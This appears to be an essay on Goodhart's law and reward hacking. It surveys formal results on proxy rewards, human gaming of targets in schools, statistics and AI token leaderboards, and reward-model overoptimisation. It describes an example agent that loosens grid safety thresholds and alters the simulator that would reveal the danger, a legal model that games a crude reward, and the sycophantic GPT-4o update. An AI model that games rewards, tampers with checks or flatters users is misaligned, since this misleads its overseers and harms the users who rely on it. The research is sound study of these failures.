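Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the general rule. If the available policies include a region in which the agent can vary its action probabilities slightly in every direction, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so a reward function defines a direction in the space of those frequencies. Unless two reward functions define the same direction, some small change in policy raises the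 expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. The result still holds for the set of policies that score almost as high as possible on the proxy, because that set also includes such a region.

If the agent has only a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small correction, that the policies' frequencies must not all lie on one line. The paper also considers an agent with the right reward but a flawed model of the world. If the agent has enough policies to choose from, such a model will almost always rank some pair of them wrongly, and in this case a finite list does not guarantee a useful exception.

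Two reward functions drawn as arrows one degree apart count as hackable, even though most ways of improving one would also improve the other. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause harm. They also point out that it counts cases too unlikely to worry about, such as a robot that is learning to wash dishes but discovers how to solve climate change instead and scores badly on dishes.

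*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some ordinary base policy, such as typical human driving, and reward hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy gives a worse true result than that policy. If the baseline is the town's starting budget, with a true value of 2.77, the third row of the table (3.41) is not reward hacking, but the fourth (1.94) is. Under the stricter definition, the proxy was already hackable because it ranks the third row above the second.

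### The 2026 result on catastrophe

Most known cases of reward hacking have been harmless, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy acknowledge in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), but they set out conditions under which it would be catastrophic. They study objectives that score outcomes instead of actions. Such an objective could reward a machine for curing cancer even if its designers didn't know how to do it themselves, but it would also reward methods they had never thought of. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that manages an electricity grid's software has to reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator that would have revealed the danger.

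One definition of catastrophe is an expected result worse than some threshold between the results of two robots. The first robot is untrained and moves at random, so it falls over and does little damage. The second is superintelligent and maximises a randomly chosen objective. It would rearrange the world to suit that objective, which would probably be much worse.

In the simplest version of their model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let s be the fraction of outcomes that are safe, a the chance that a capable agent could bring about any given outcome, and v the required probability of a safe result. To meet that requirement, the objective must contain at least

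(1 ÷ a) × [v log₂(v ÷ s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v) ÷ (1 − s))]

bits of information about what the designer wants. The part in square brackets is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. Dividing by a allows for the possibility that this outcome turns out to be unattainable, so that the agent needs a long list of alternatives. If the objective contains less information than this, an agent that knows its environment and maximises the objective will miss the requirement.

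Describing an outcome in full takes far more information than picking out a safe one. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a full description of one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes, which is more than any designer could supply. If one outcome in a million is safe, a is one in a billion and v is 0.9, the formula for picking out a safe outcome gives about 17 billion bits, or roughly 2 gigabytes. That is a lot to learn about people's preferences, but not obviously impossible.

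The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, that good outcomes are no easier to reach than bad ones, and that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. The last assumption doesn't hold for real preferences, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike a similar one. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes in a group are equally good. They argue that this would not reduce the required information much, but their argument assumes that a whole group is no easier to reach than any single outcome in it. That seems wrong in most cases, because an agent that cannot produce one exact sequence of events in which the power stays on can usually produce another.

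Their result for limited agents is more encouraging. If a penalty keeps the agent close to harmless default behaviour, and some of the defaults are better than others, then the agent can do better than the defaults under some objective and some level of optimisation pressure, however little information the designer can supply. They call this Goldilocks' Law. A designer can't use it to work out which level is right, and the improvement may be tiny. They also accept that the designer's task would be easier if the objective could change as the agent worked.

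### Whether value is fragile

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, has made the broader claim that human value is fragile. He thinks it has many components, and that a future shaped by all but one of them could be worthless. A powerful machine with every human value except the dislike of boredom might repeat one perfect experience for ever. A machine that lacked only the value people place on contact with reality might put everyone into a pleasant simulation. He has also suggested that small changes to an exact definition of worthwhile happiness would rapidly reduce the value of the resulting future.

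The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers extremal failure the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument that maximising an incomplete measure does harm. Two sets of values may agree about everyday choices but disagree about options that a machine finds by searching a vastly larger space. If the option that ranks highest by one set is no better than a random arrangement of matter by the other, it is probably worth nothing by that other set. Carlsmith notes that the argument is not conclusive and needs a better account of when and why the two sets stop agreeing.

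Carlsmith then asks what the argument would imply about people. Some of his friends think a life of perfect experiences in a simulation would be fine, so by Yudkowsky's standard their ideal future might be worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, agree about most ordinary choices with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might empty it. Taken far enough, the argument implies that you could not trust even yourself after a book had slightly changed your mind. Carlsmith describes the idea that everyone would agree after enough reflection as a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended.

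He thinks the values of a great many other people would lead to a good future, and that this may be a reason to doubt that value is so fragile in the case of AI too.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, accepts that people's values may still differ even after long reflection. If so, an AI system whose values fell within the human range would be no worse, on average, than a human stranger in the same position. The risk then depends on how close its values have to be to ours, which nobody knows. She also objects that Yudkowsky's examples remove a component entirely, whereas a system that learns from a lot of data is more likely to get every component slightly wrong. She points out that a face without a nose looks nothing like a normal face, but that image generators rarely leave out the nose.

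The town's budget supports her distinction. If the software includes all three logarithms but gives the parks a weight of 0.8 instead of 1, it spends about £3.4 million on them, and value is 4.14, almost the maximum. Even with a weight of 0.1, the parks get £0.57 million and value is 2.93, still above the starting level; value falls drastically only as the weight approaches zero.

Other small errors do more damage. Suppose the software adds up the money spent and counts a pound on schools as worth 1% more than a pound elsewhere. When each service has about £4 million, this measure is almost exactly right about the effect of moving a few pounds. But the highest score comes from spending all £12 million on schools, and value falls without limit as spending on the other two services approaches zero.

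*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another kind of small error, in which the proxy also rewards a step towards the goal. Suppose an agent earns 100 points for reaching the goal but must then wait 1,000 turns before it can try again. If the proxy also gives 5 points for every turn spent at the halfway stage, the agent earns about 0.1 points a turn by reaching the goal repeatedly and 5 points a turn by staying halfway, so an agent that maximises its average score will never reach the goal.

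Grace admits that she can't describe a slight difference in values that would be disastrous, and these examples don't settle the matter, since nobody knows whether errors in learned values would resemble them. Her comparison with faces is a more serious weakness, because an image generator produces typical faces rather than the picture that scores highest on some test of what a face is. In 2015, Anh Nguyen and colleagues showed that image-recognition networks can identify objects with high confidence in pictures that people find unrecognisable. A system could therefore learn human values as well as today's systems have learned faces and still go wrong if it searched hard enough for the highest score. Grace also doubts that most AI systems will search that hard. She argues that if small errors in a maximiser's goals are so harmful, customers and companies have a reason to prefer systems that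 maximise less.

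## How people change their behaviour when a measure becomes a target

Teachers, scientists and governments react to the numbers by which other people judge them, whereas the schools and parks in the town's budget did not react to the software's formula. Those judged by a number can raise it in ways that add nothing to the goal, or that work against it.

### Causal and adversarial failure

Two of Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms involve someone acting on the measure. In causal failure, this is done by the people who want the goal, and in adversarial failure by other people with their own aims. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes causal failure as intervening on one of two things that are related but not causally, so the other may not change.

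American pupils who take algebra early tend to go further in mathematics. In 2002 the Charlotte-Mecklenburg school district in North Carolina began moving many more pupils into algebra by the eighth grade, when they are about 13. The share of middling pupils who took it that early rose from less than half to nearly 90%. Charles Clotfelter, Helen Ladd and Jacob Vigdor later found that the pupils affected did worse on the algebra test and were no more likely, and in some cases less likely, to pass the next courses on time. Taking algebra early had mostly been a sign that a pupil was ready for it. The failure was purely causal, since nobody in Charlotte cheated or wanted to mislead the district.

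A small trial would probably have exposed the mistake, because a pupil's readiness for algebra doesn't depend on what anyone hopes to gain from the result. Trials are much less useful for detecting adversarial failure. If a school tries out a new test when nothing depends on the scores, teachers have no reason to coach pupils for it, so the test will look sound until the school starts using it.

### When some people can inflate a score more cheaply

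Suppose that each person would score A if nothing depended on the result, where A is their ability and has a variance of 1 across the population. They can add x points by cramming, hiring a tutor or cheating, at a cost of x² ÷ 2k. The number k is larger for people who can inflate their scores cheaply. If every point is worth s to them (the stakes), they do best by adding

x = s × k

points. Let k average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and let it be unrelated to ability. The inflation then has a variance of 0.25s², and the correlation between score and ability is

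1 ÷ √(1 + 0.25s²)

| Stakes, s | Correlation of score with ability | Correlation of score with k | Average cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 8 |

At stakes of 4, ability accounts for only a fifth of the variance in scores, and the score mainly measures how easily people can inflate it. The score becomes a worse measure of ability because k differs between people. If everyone had the same k, they would all add the same number of points and the ranking would be as good as before, although they would all have spent effort on inflating their scores.

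An employer can still use an inflated score. If ability and k are roughly normal, the best scorer out of 1,000 has an average ability 3.2 standard deviations above the mean when nobody inflates, 2.3 at stakes of 2 and 1.4 at stakes of 4. In this model, inflation makes the score steadily less informative as the stakes rise, but never worse than choosing at random. The larger harm may be the wasted effort, which quadruples when the stakes double.

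*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses a more general model of this kind. People differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can do more. As the stakes rise, observers learn more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. The paper also describes how showing people's actions to a new audience can make those actions less informative to the existing one. For instance, if landlords and employers begin to check credit scores as well as lenders, people have more reason to manage their scores, and lenders learn less from them.

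The result depends on k being unrelated to ability. If k rose exactly in step with ability, the correlation would stay at 1 whatever the stakes, because the ablest people would also add the most points. This may be roughly true of a hard exam that able pupils find easier to revise for. It is less likely when inflation depends on money for tutors or willingness to cheat.

### Test scores in Chicago and Texas

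In 1996 Chicago began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and to hold back pupils who scored below a cutoff. This gave teachers and head teachers a new reason to alter answer sheets. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for two signs of such cheating in Iowa Test results for pupils in the third to seventh grades (NBER, *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*). One was a class whose scores jumped in one year and fell back the next, since gains from altered answers would not carry over to the next year's test. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils in one room giving the same run of answers.

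Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that the amount of cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. Their method of detecting cheating could wrongly flag a class that had been lucky or well taught. *Catching Cheating Teachers* describes how the school system checked for this in spring 2002 by retesting more than 100 classrooms. Scores fell sharply in the classes flagged as likely cheats, while other classes with large gains and classes picked at random kept their gains.

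The retest is good evidence that the method works and that most of Chicago's gains were not faked. But it used the same kind of test, so a class that had spent the year practicing that kind of question would also have kept its gains, whether or not its pupils could use what they had learned anywhere else.

A different test can check whether rising scores reflect better learning. In 2000 Stephen Klein and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, compared the rapid gains on Texas's state test in the 1990s with Texan pupils' results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress. The federal government gives the national test to samples of pupils, and teachers neither gain nor lose by the results. In mathematics, Texan fourth-graders improved more than other Americans on the national test, but by less than they had on the state test. Texan eighth-graders did not improve more than their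 peers elsewhere. The gap between white pupils and black and Hispanic pupils shrank fast on the state test but grew slightly on the national one.

The two tests cover slightly different material, and pupils may try less hard when nothing depends on the result, but neither easily explains why the gap moved in opposite directions on the two tests. Some of the gains in Texas were real, but a good part seems to have been specific to the state test.

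Besides cheating or drilling, teachers can shift their attention to pupils close to the pass mark. A 2010 study by Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach found that scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest, both when Chicago introduced its rules and when a federal law imposed similar ones in 2002. A school that gains only when a pupil reaches the pass mark has little reason to help one who is far below it. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's account of jobs with several tasks, in which people put more effort into the tasks that are rewarded.

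### Citations and economic growth

A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. Universities use the h-index in hiring and promotion. In *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, Koltun and Hafner (2021) analysed millions of articles and hundreds of millions of citations in biology, computer science, economics and physics. They found that the correlation between researchers' h-indexes and the awards they had won had fallen substantially over time.

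Koltun and Hafner link the decline to changes in authorship. A paper from a large particle-physics experiment may have 3,000 authors, and its citations count in full towards each author's h-index. A fractional version of the index divides each paper's citations by its number of authors, so a paper with 6,000 citations and 3,000 authors gives each author two citations. This version tracked awards better than the other measures they tried.

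Some scientists probably do add each other's names to papers to raise their scores. But building a particle detector requires a large team, and large collaborations would have grown without the h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed only in 2005. The decline therefore resembles the breakdown of the British money equations after 1971, which also had an outside cause. The study is better evidence that the h-index has stopped working in some fields than that its use as a target caused the failure.

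Evidence of deliberate inflation is stronger for economic growth. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared the growth governments report with changes in the light satellites record at night. Light at night increases with economic activity, and governments don't compile the figures. For the same increase in light, autocracies report more growth than democracies. Martinez estimates that they overstate annual growth by about 35%, so true growth of 4% would appear as about 5.4%.

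Martinez controls for many differences between countries and finds that the discrepancy between reported growth and night-time light is larger where a government has more to gain from exaggerating or less to stop it. In an interview, *Harris School of Public Policy's Luis Martinez exposes way dictators exaggerate economic performance*, he adds that the excess growth appears in public investment and government spending, which outsiders cannot check, but not in trade figures, which other countries can compare with their own. Autocracies lighting their streets less as they get richer would not produce that pattern.

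Officials may have strong personal reasons to report the figures their leaders want. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, a summary of the research, reports that the Soviet Union executed the civil servants in charge of its 1937 census because the results were unsatisfactory. Satellite data on night lights have so far been a good check on official GDP figures, partly because governments gain nothing by appearing brighter. If lenders began to set interest rates by night lights, a finance ministry could have more lights left on to reduce its borrowing costs.

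### Rat tails and AI tokens

In 1902 the French administration in Hanoi, worried about plague, offered the public a small payment for every rat killed. People only needed to hand in the tail, so officials would not have to dispose of the bodies. The historian Michael Vann found in the colonial archives that officials soon noticed live rats without tails, which could go on breeding. They also discovered people raising rats on the edge of the city, and ended the scheme. The tail count, which had been reliable while paid hunters worked the sewers, became a poor measure of rats killed once anybody could profit from a tail.

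In a better-known story, British officials in Delhi offered a bounty on cobras, and people bred the snakes for the money. Nobody seems to have found a record of this from the time, so it should count as a parable, although the economist Horst Siebert took the title of a 2001 book from it and Manheim and Garrabrant named a form of adversarial failure after it. The Hanoi case illustrates the same point and is documented.

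Technology companies repeated something like the Hanoi scheme in 2026 with tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process and AI companies charge for. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its software developers to use AI every week, and it tracked their token use on internal leaderboards. The Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* reported in May that some employees were giving AI agents needless tasks to raise their counts. Amazon had told staff that the figures would not affect their performance reviews, but several believed managers were looking at them anyway. The company replied, in PYMNTS's *Amazon Workers Say Pressure Leads to Needless AI Use* (2026), that it had no central mandate to use AI and tracked tokens to understand cost and efficiency.

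An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics that covered more than 85,000 staff and gave the heaviest token users titles such as "Token Legend". The Information, a technology news site, revealed it in April. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that the top user's tokens alone could have cost $1.4 million. The leaderboard disappeared two days after the news broke. Meta says the employee took it down without being asked.

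The most detailed account comes from Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. A Microsoft engineer described asking an AI system questions that the documentation already answered, and requesting prototypes of features they did not intend to build. The engineer was new and did not want managers to think they used too little AI. At Salesforce, a program on each engineer's computer showed the minimum they should spend, which one week was $100 on one coding tool and $70 on another. Engineers could also look up what their colleagues spent, and many aimed to spend slightly more than average, which would keep raising the average if everyone did it.

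These accounts rest mostly on a few unnamed employees, and nobody has published an estimate of how much of the usage was waste. The companies also may not have missed their goal. One long-serving Meta engineer told Gergely that higher usage was probably the real aim, because records of engineers working with AI could help train Meta's own coding model. But invented tasks would make poor training data.

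Some executives had treated token use almost as an achievement in itself. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in March that he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of a salary on tokens and getting five to ten times as much done, and that there should be no limit. By June, when Meta expected internal AI costs in the billions, Bosworth was telling staff that token use alone was not a measure of impact, according to The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing*.

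Amazon still measures tokens and lines of code but warns against treating them as targets. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a company memo, published in late October, that calls these counts "deeply flawed" ways to judge productivity but says they still "correlate well with the outputs that matter". Both statements can be true, though the correlation is likely to weaken if engineers expect managers to act on it. The memo encourages managers to check whether the heaviest users' output has also risen. Farhan Thawar, Shopify's head of engineering, was already doing something similar by checking what the biggest spenders were building. Shopify also renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition.

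### Hospital waiting times and university admissions

Targets sometimes work. Around 2001 the British government set progressively shorter limits on how long patients in England could wait for planned hospital treatment. It published ratings of hospitals, and managers who missed the limits could lose their jobs. Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but no such regime. In papers of 2008 and 2010, they found that long waits had become less common in England relative to Scotland. They also looked for the usual side effects of targets, but found no evidence that hospitals had cut back on work the government monitored less closely or that patients left hospital in worse health.

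Some hospitals gamed the waiting-time targets. The limits for outpatients applied to first appointments, and Bristol Eye Hospital met them partly by cancelling and delaying follow-up visits. The hospital's clinical director told members of Parliament that at least 25 patients had lost some of their sight as a result. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this pattern, and national averages can conceal such cases. Still, most patients who waited less were better off.

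A short wait is part of what patients want, unlike a rat's tail or a token. A hospital that treats people sooner has achieved some of the goal whatever its motives, so it can cheat only by falsifying its records or neglecting something else. Auditors can look for false records, and Propper's group looked for neglect in other areas of care. Chicago's reading scores were less directly tied to the goal, because a school could raise them without teaching anyone to read.

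Giving up a measure also has drawbacks. After 2020 the University of California stopped considering scores on the SAT and ACT admissions tests and relied more on school grades. In November 2025 a working group at its San Diego campus reported that the number of new students whose mathematics was below high-school level had risen nearly thirtyfold in five years, and that they made up about one in eight new students. More than a quarter of the students in the university's most basic remedial course in 2024 had earned perfect mathematics grades at school.

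Dropping the tests was one of several causes. These students had lost months of school to the pandemic, the campus was admitting more people from schools with few resources, and grades had been rising for decades. But without test scores, the university could no longer spot applicants whose high grades were out of line with their scores. Dropping the tests also made admission depend more on grades, which teachers award by different standards and under pressure from pupils and parents. People who object to a test because families can pay for coaching should also consider how easily the same families could inflate whatever replaces it.

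### Whether a measure changes what people want

The Microsoft engineer knew that the prototypes were useless. Some writers think a measure can do more harm by making people forget the difference between the score and the goal.

The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler introduced the term "surrogation" in 2012 for managers losing sight of a strategy and acting as though the measure of it were the strategy. For example, a bank that wants loyal customers might track survey scores, and its managers might come to think of high scores as loyalty itself. In the researchers' experiments, people played the role of managers, and those whose pay depended on a single measure of the strategy showed more surrogation than those whose pay depended on several. In a second paper, in 2013, the researchers found less surrogation among people who had helped to choose the strategy.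 The usual explanation for surrogation is that people faced with a difficult question, such as whether customers are loyal, tend to answer an easier one without noticing.

Continuing to follow a measure that brings no reward, or that plainly conflicts with the strategy, suggests that people have confused the measure with the strategy. Following a measure to earn a bonus is not a sign of confusion, because anyone would do it. Experiments can create the first kind of situation, but they are short and use invented companies that participants have no attachment to. They are therefore reasonable evidence of a habit of thought, but weak evidence of a lasting change in values.

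In what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls "value capture", someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the simplified version takes over their reasoning. For example, someone might buy a step counter to get healthier and end up caring about steps, or a student might come to university out of curiosity and leave caring about a grade average. Nguyen says something similar happened to him as a young philosopher, when he began to choose his topics with journal rankings in mind.

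In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why scores are so enjoyable in games and so dispiriting at work. A climber or a board-game player takes on a simple goal for an evening, for the sake of the struggle, and can drop it afterwards. A student can't drop a grade average so easily, because universities and employers keep using it. Institutions also need numbers that mean the same thing to people who have never met, so their measures leave out whatever depends on local knowledge. Nguyen thinks value capture, in which people take their values from an institution's measure, would be a loss even if the measure were accurate and nobody gamed it, because people would stop fitting their values to their own lives.

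If he is right, value capture is harder to correct than gaming. A teacher who drills pupils for the test and regrets it still knows what the test was for, and may report the problem. A teacher who has come to see high scores as the purpose of teaching will not complain, because by their own standards nothing is wrong. In the notation used here, gaming makes M diverge from G, while value capture replaces G with M.

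Some of the best evidence comes from American law schools. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed more than 200 people for *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), a study of the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings. Schools moved money into scholarships for applicants with high test scores, and some applicants seemed to equate a school's rank with its quality. Deans often said they thought the rankings were foolish but followed them because students and donors did. The deans were responding to pressure, much like the engineers with their tokens. The applicants are closer to what Nguyen describes, although a student who expects employers to care about rank also has a good practical reason to care about it.

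Experiments outside the workplace separate these explanations a little better. In 2016 Jordan Etkin reported six studies in which people coloured shapes, walked or read, some with a running count of how much they had done and some without. Nobody paid them for a higher count. Those who could see the count often did more, enjoyed it less and were less inclined to continue afterwards. So a number can change how an activity feels even when no reward depends on it. Value capture suggests that people would become attached to the number, but these people mostly seem to have found the activity more like work.

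An effect can also outlast the incentive that caused it. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Israel, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals at those centres roughly doubled and stayed at that level after the fine was dropped. Parents had apparently stopped seeing lateness as an imposition on the staff and begun to see it as something they could buy. However, the incentive was a price rather than a score, and the researchers followed the parents for only a few weeks after the fine ended.

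When the University of Virginia's medical school replaced grades with pass or fail for the first two years, its students became happier and did about as well in their courses and national examinations as the graded class before them. If they had come to care only about grades, they should have worked less once the grades were gone, but they may have kept working because they still had examinations ahead of them. Testing Nguyen's claim properly would require asking people what they value before a measure arrives and again some years after it has gone. So far, there is good evidence that measures change what people do and pay attention to, some evidence that they change what people enjoy, and very little that they permanently replace what people want.

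## What happens when AI systems are trained on a proxy

A company that trains a chatbot faces much the same problem as a school or a hospital manager. It wants good answers, but it can reward only what it can score. Training makes many small adjustments to the chatbot, each meant to raise the score.

### From human choices to a score

Developers usually start from a base model, which has learned to predict text and can produce both good and bad answers to the same question. They then turn people's opinions of answers into a score and train the model to give answers that score well.

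1. The base model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person chooses the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices.
2. Developers train a reward model to give every answer a number, r, so that the numbers predict the choices. In the usual version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores one point more than B, that chance is 73%.
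3. The chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

People judge only a sample of answers in the first step, but in the third step the reward model scores everything the chatbot writes, including kinds of answer that no rater saw.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows what this training would produce if it worked perfectly. Developers normally include the penalty for leaving the starting point that was described earlier. If λ is the strength of that penalty, then

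new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r ÷ λ)

where ∝ means "in proportion to". With a large λ the chatbot hardly changes. As λ approaches zero, it gives only the answer with the highest reward.

### A rare bad answer with the highest reward

Gans gives an example with three answers. The base model gives the good answer 49% of the time, the middling one 49% and the bad one 2%. Their true quality, the chance that a user would find them acceptable, is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. The reward model's score is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature, on which the answers score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The rewards are therefore 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the bad answer gets the highest reward.

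A developer could easily miss this in the base model's ordinary output. Reward and quality correlate at 0.88 across its answers, and someone who read 30 of them would probably not see the bad one. Gans calculates the average quality at the start of training and in the limit of hard training, and the formula also gives it for the stages in between.

| Penalty, λ | Good | Middling | Bad | Average reward | Average quality |
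|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, training mostly replaces middling answers with good ones, because each replacement raises the reward by 0.14. Once the middling answers are gone, the only way to raise the reward is to replace good answers with bad ones, for a gain of 0.02 each. Between the third row and the last, average reward rises by 0.02 and average quality falls by more than half. The fall in quality doesn't require heavy-tailed errors, since every reward lies between 0 and 1.

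Gans proves that if the reward were equal to the true quality, training could never make the average answer worse, however weak the penalty. So the harm in the example comes entirely from the irrelevant feature. But the numbers are invented, so the example doesn't show whether real reward models give high scores to bad answers that training could find.

### How true reward rises and then falls

To answer that, researchers have to measure true quality at many levels of optimisation pressure, which takes a very large number of human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided that expense by using a model in place of human raters. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reports the OpenAI result that Kwa and colleagues tried to explain.

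Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the truth. This "gold" model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these choices and kept the rest for testing. They then used two methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n, to raise the scores that the smaller models gave a chatbot's answers. In best-of-n, the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model selects the one with the highest score.

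In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's own score went on rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised chatbot and the original. These formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Roughly, α sets how fast the answers improve at the start, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The decline can be very slow. If the score peaked at n = 100 answers, the gain would not disappear until n reached about five million.

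Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it accurately predicted results for n up to 60,000. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning can't be compared by their divergence, because reinforcement learning moves the chatbot much further from its starting point for the same improvement.

If the errors had been independent and normally distributed, the gold score would have kept rising, just as the best of a million job applicants was better than the best of a thousand. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed the decline mainly to extremal failure. For instance, longer answers may be better within the range that raters saw, so a reward model learns to reward length and keeps doing so far outside that range. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

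Gao and colleagues compared chatbots with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. The larger one had less to gain, but it did not exploit the reward model faster. They tested only two sizes, and they warn that the curves may break down for systems capable of deliberately manipulating the reward.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the "true" reward was also a model, built in the same way as the proxies. An answer that both models wrongly scored highly would count as good. If real people judged the answers, the decline could begin earlier. The curves also leave out any difference between what raters choose and what they want.

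### What more feedback can buy

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September, propose one. In their mathematical model, every possible answer has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. People make M comparisons between answers, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. If K is the divergence that the developers allow, no method of training can raise the average true reward by more than

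σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The part with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest. The best possible choice is therefore the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the best of a set of normal draws improves very slowly as the set grows. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, the gain would be at most 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000, an increase of less than 40% for 500 times as much feedback.

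This changes the practical lesson of the earlier curves. Developers can safely optimise harder when the reward model has learned from more feedback, and the allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of the amount of feedback. If it grows more slowly, developers miss possible improvements, and if it grows faster, the extra divergence can bring no further gain and risks doing harm.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the highest achievable gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. As they increased M from 600 to 300,000, the score closely followed √(ln M), which accounted for 97–99% of the variation when the choices contained no random noise. For the smallest reward model, they could not tell from the data whether this rule or a plain logarithm fit better. They selected or reweighted answers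 from a ready-made pool of 8,192 per prompt instead of training a chatbot, and the judge was again a model.

The theory explains why the gains stop, but not why they reverse. In the mathematical model, if a reward model gave each answer its expected true reward given the comparisons, no amount of optimisation would lower the average true reward. The fall that Gao and colleagues saw must therefore come from reward models that are systematically wrong about unfamiliar answers, and the new formula doesn't describe those errors.

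### A legal model that stopped answering

Researchers don't need a gold model when the questions have known answers. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on legal questions with a deliberately crude reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words, regardless of whether the answer was right. They then tested the model on 320 yes-or-no questions.

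The reward rose steadily during training, while accuracy fell from 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 7%. Accuracy fell because the model mostly stopped giving answers, rather than because it became worse at law. Before training, 90% of its responses contained a clear yes or no in the required form, and afterwards only 11% did. The reward kept increasing with length beyond the limit on how much the model could write, so responses grew until the limit cut off the answer, which was supposed to come last. When the model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before, but the 66% is based on only about 35 answers.

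The experiment shows how a part of the goal that the reward leaves out can disappear completely, as the parks did in the town's budget. It provides little evidence of how often this happens, because no developer would seriously use such a reward.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

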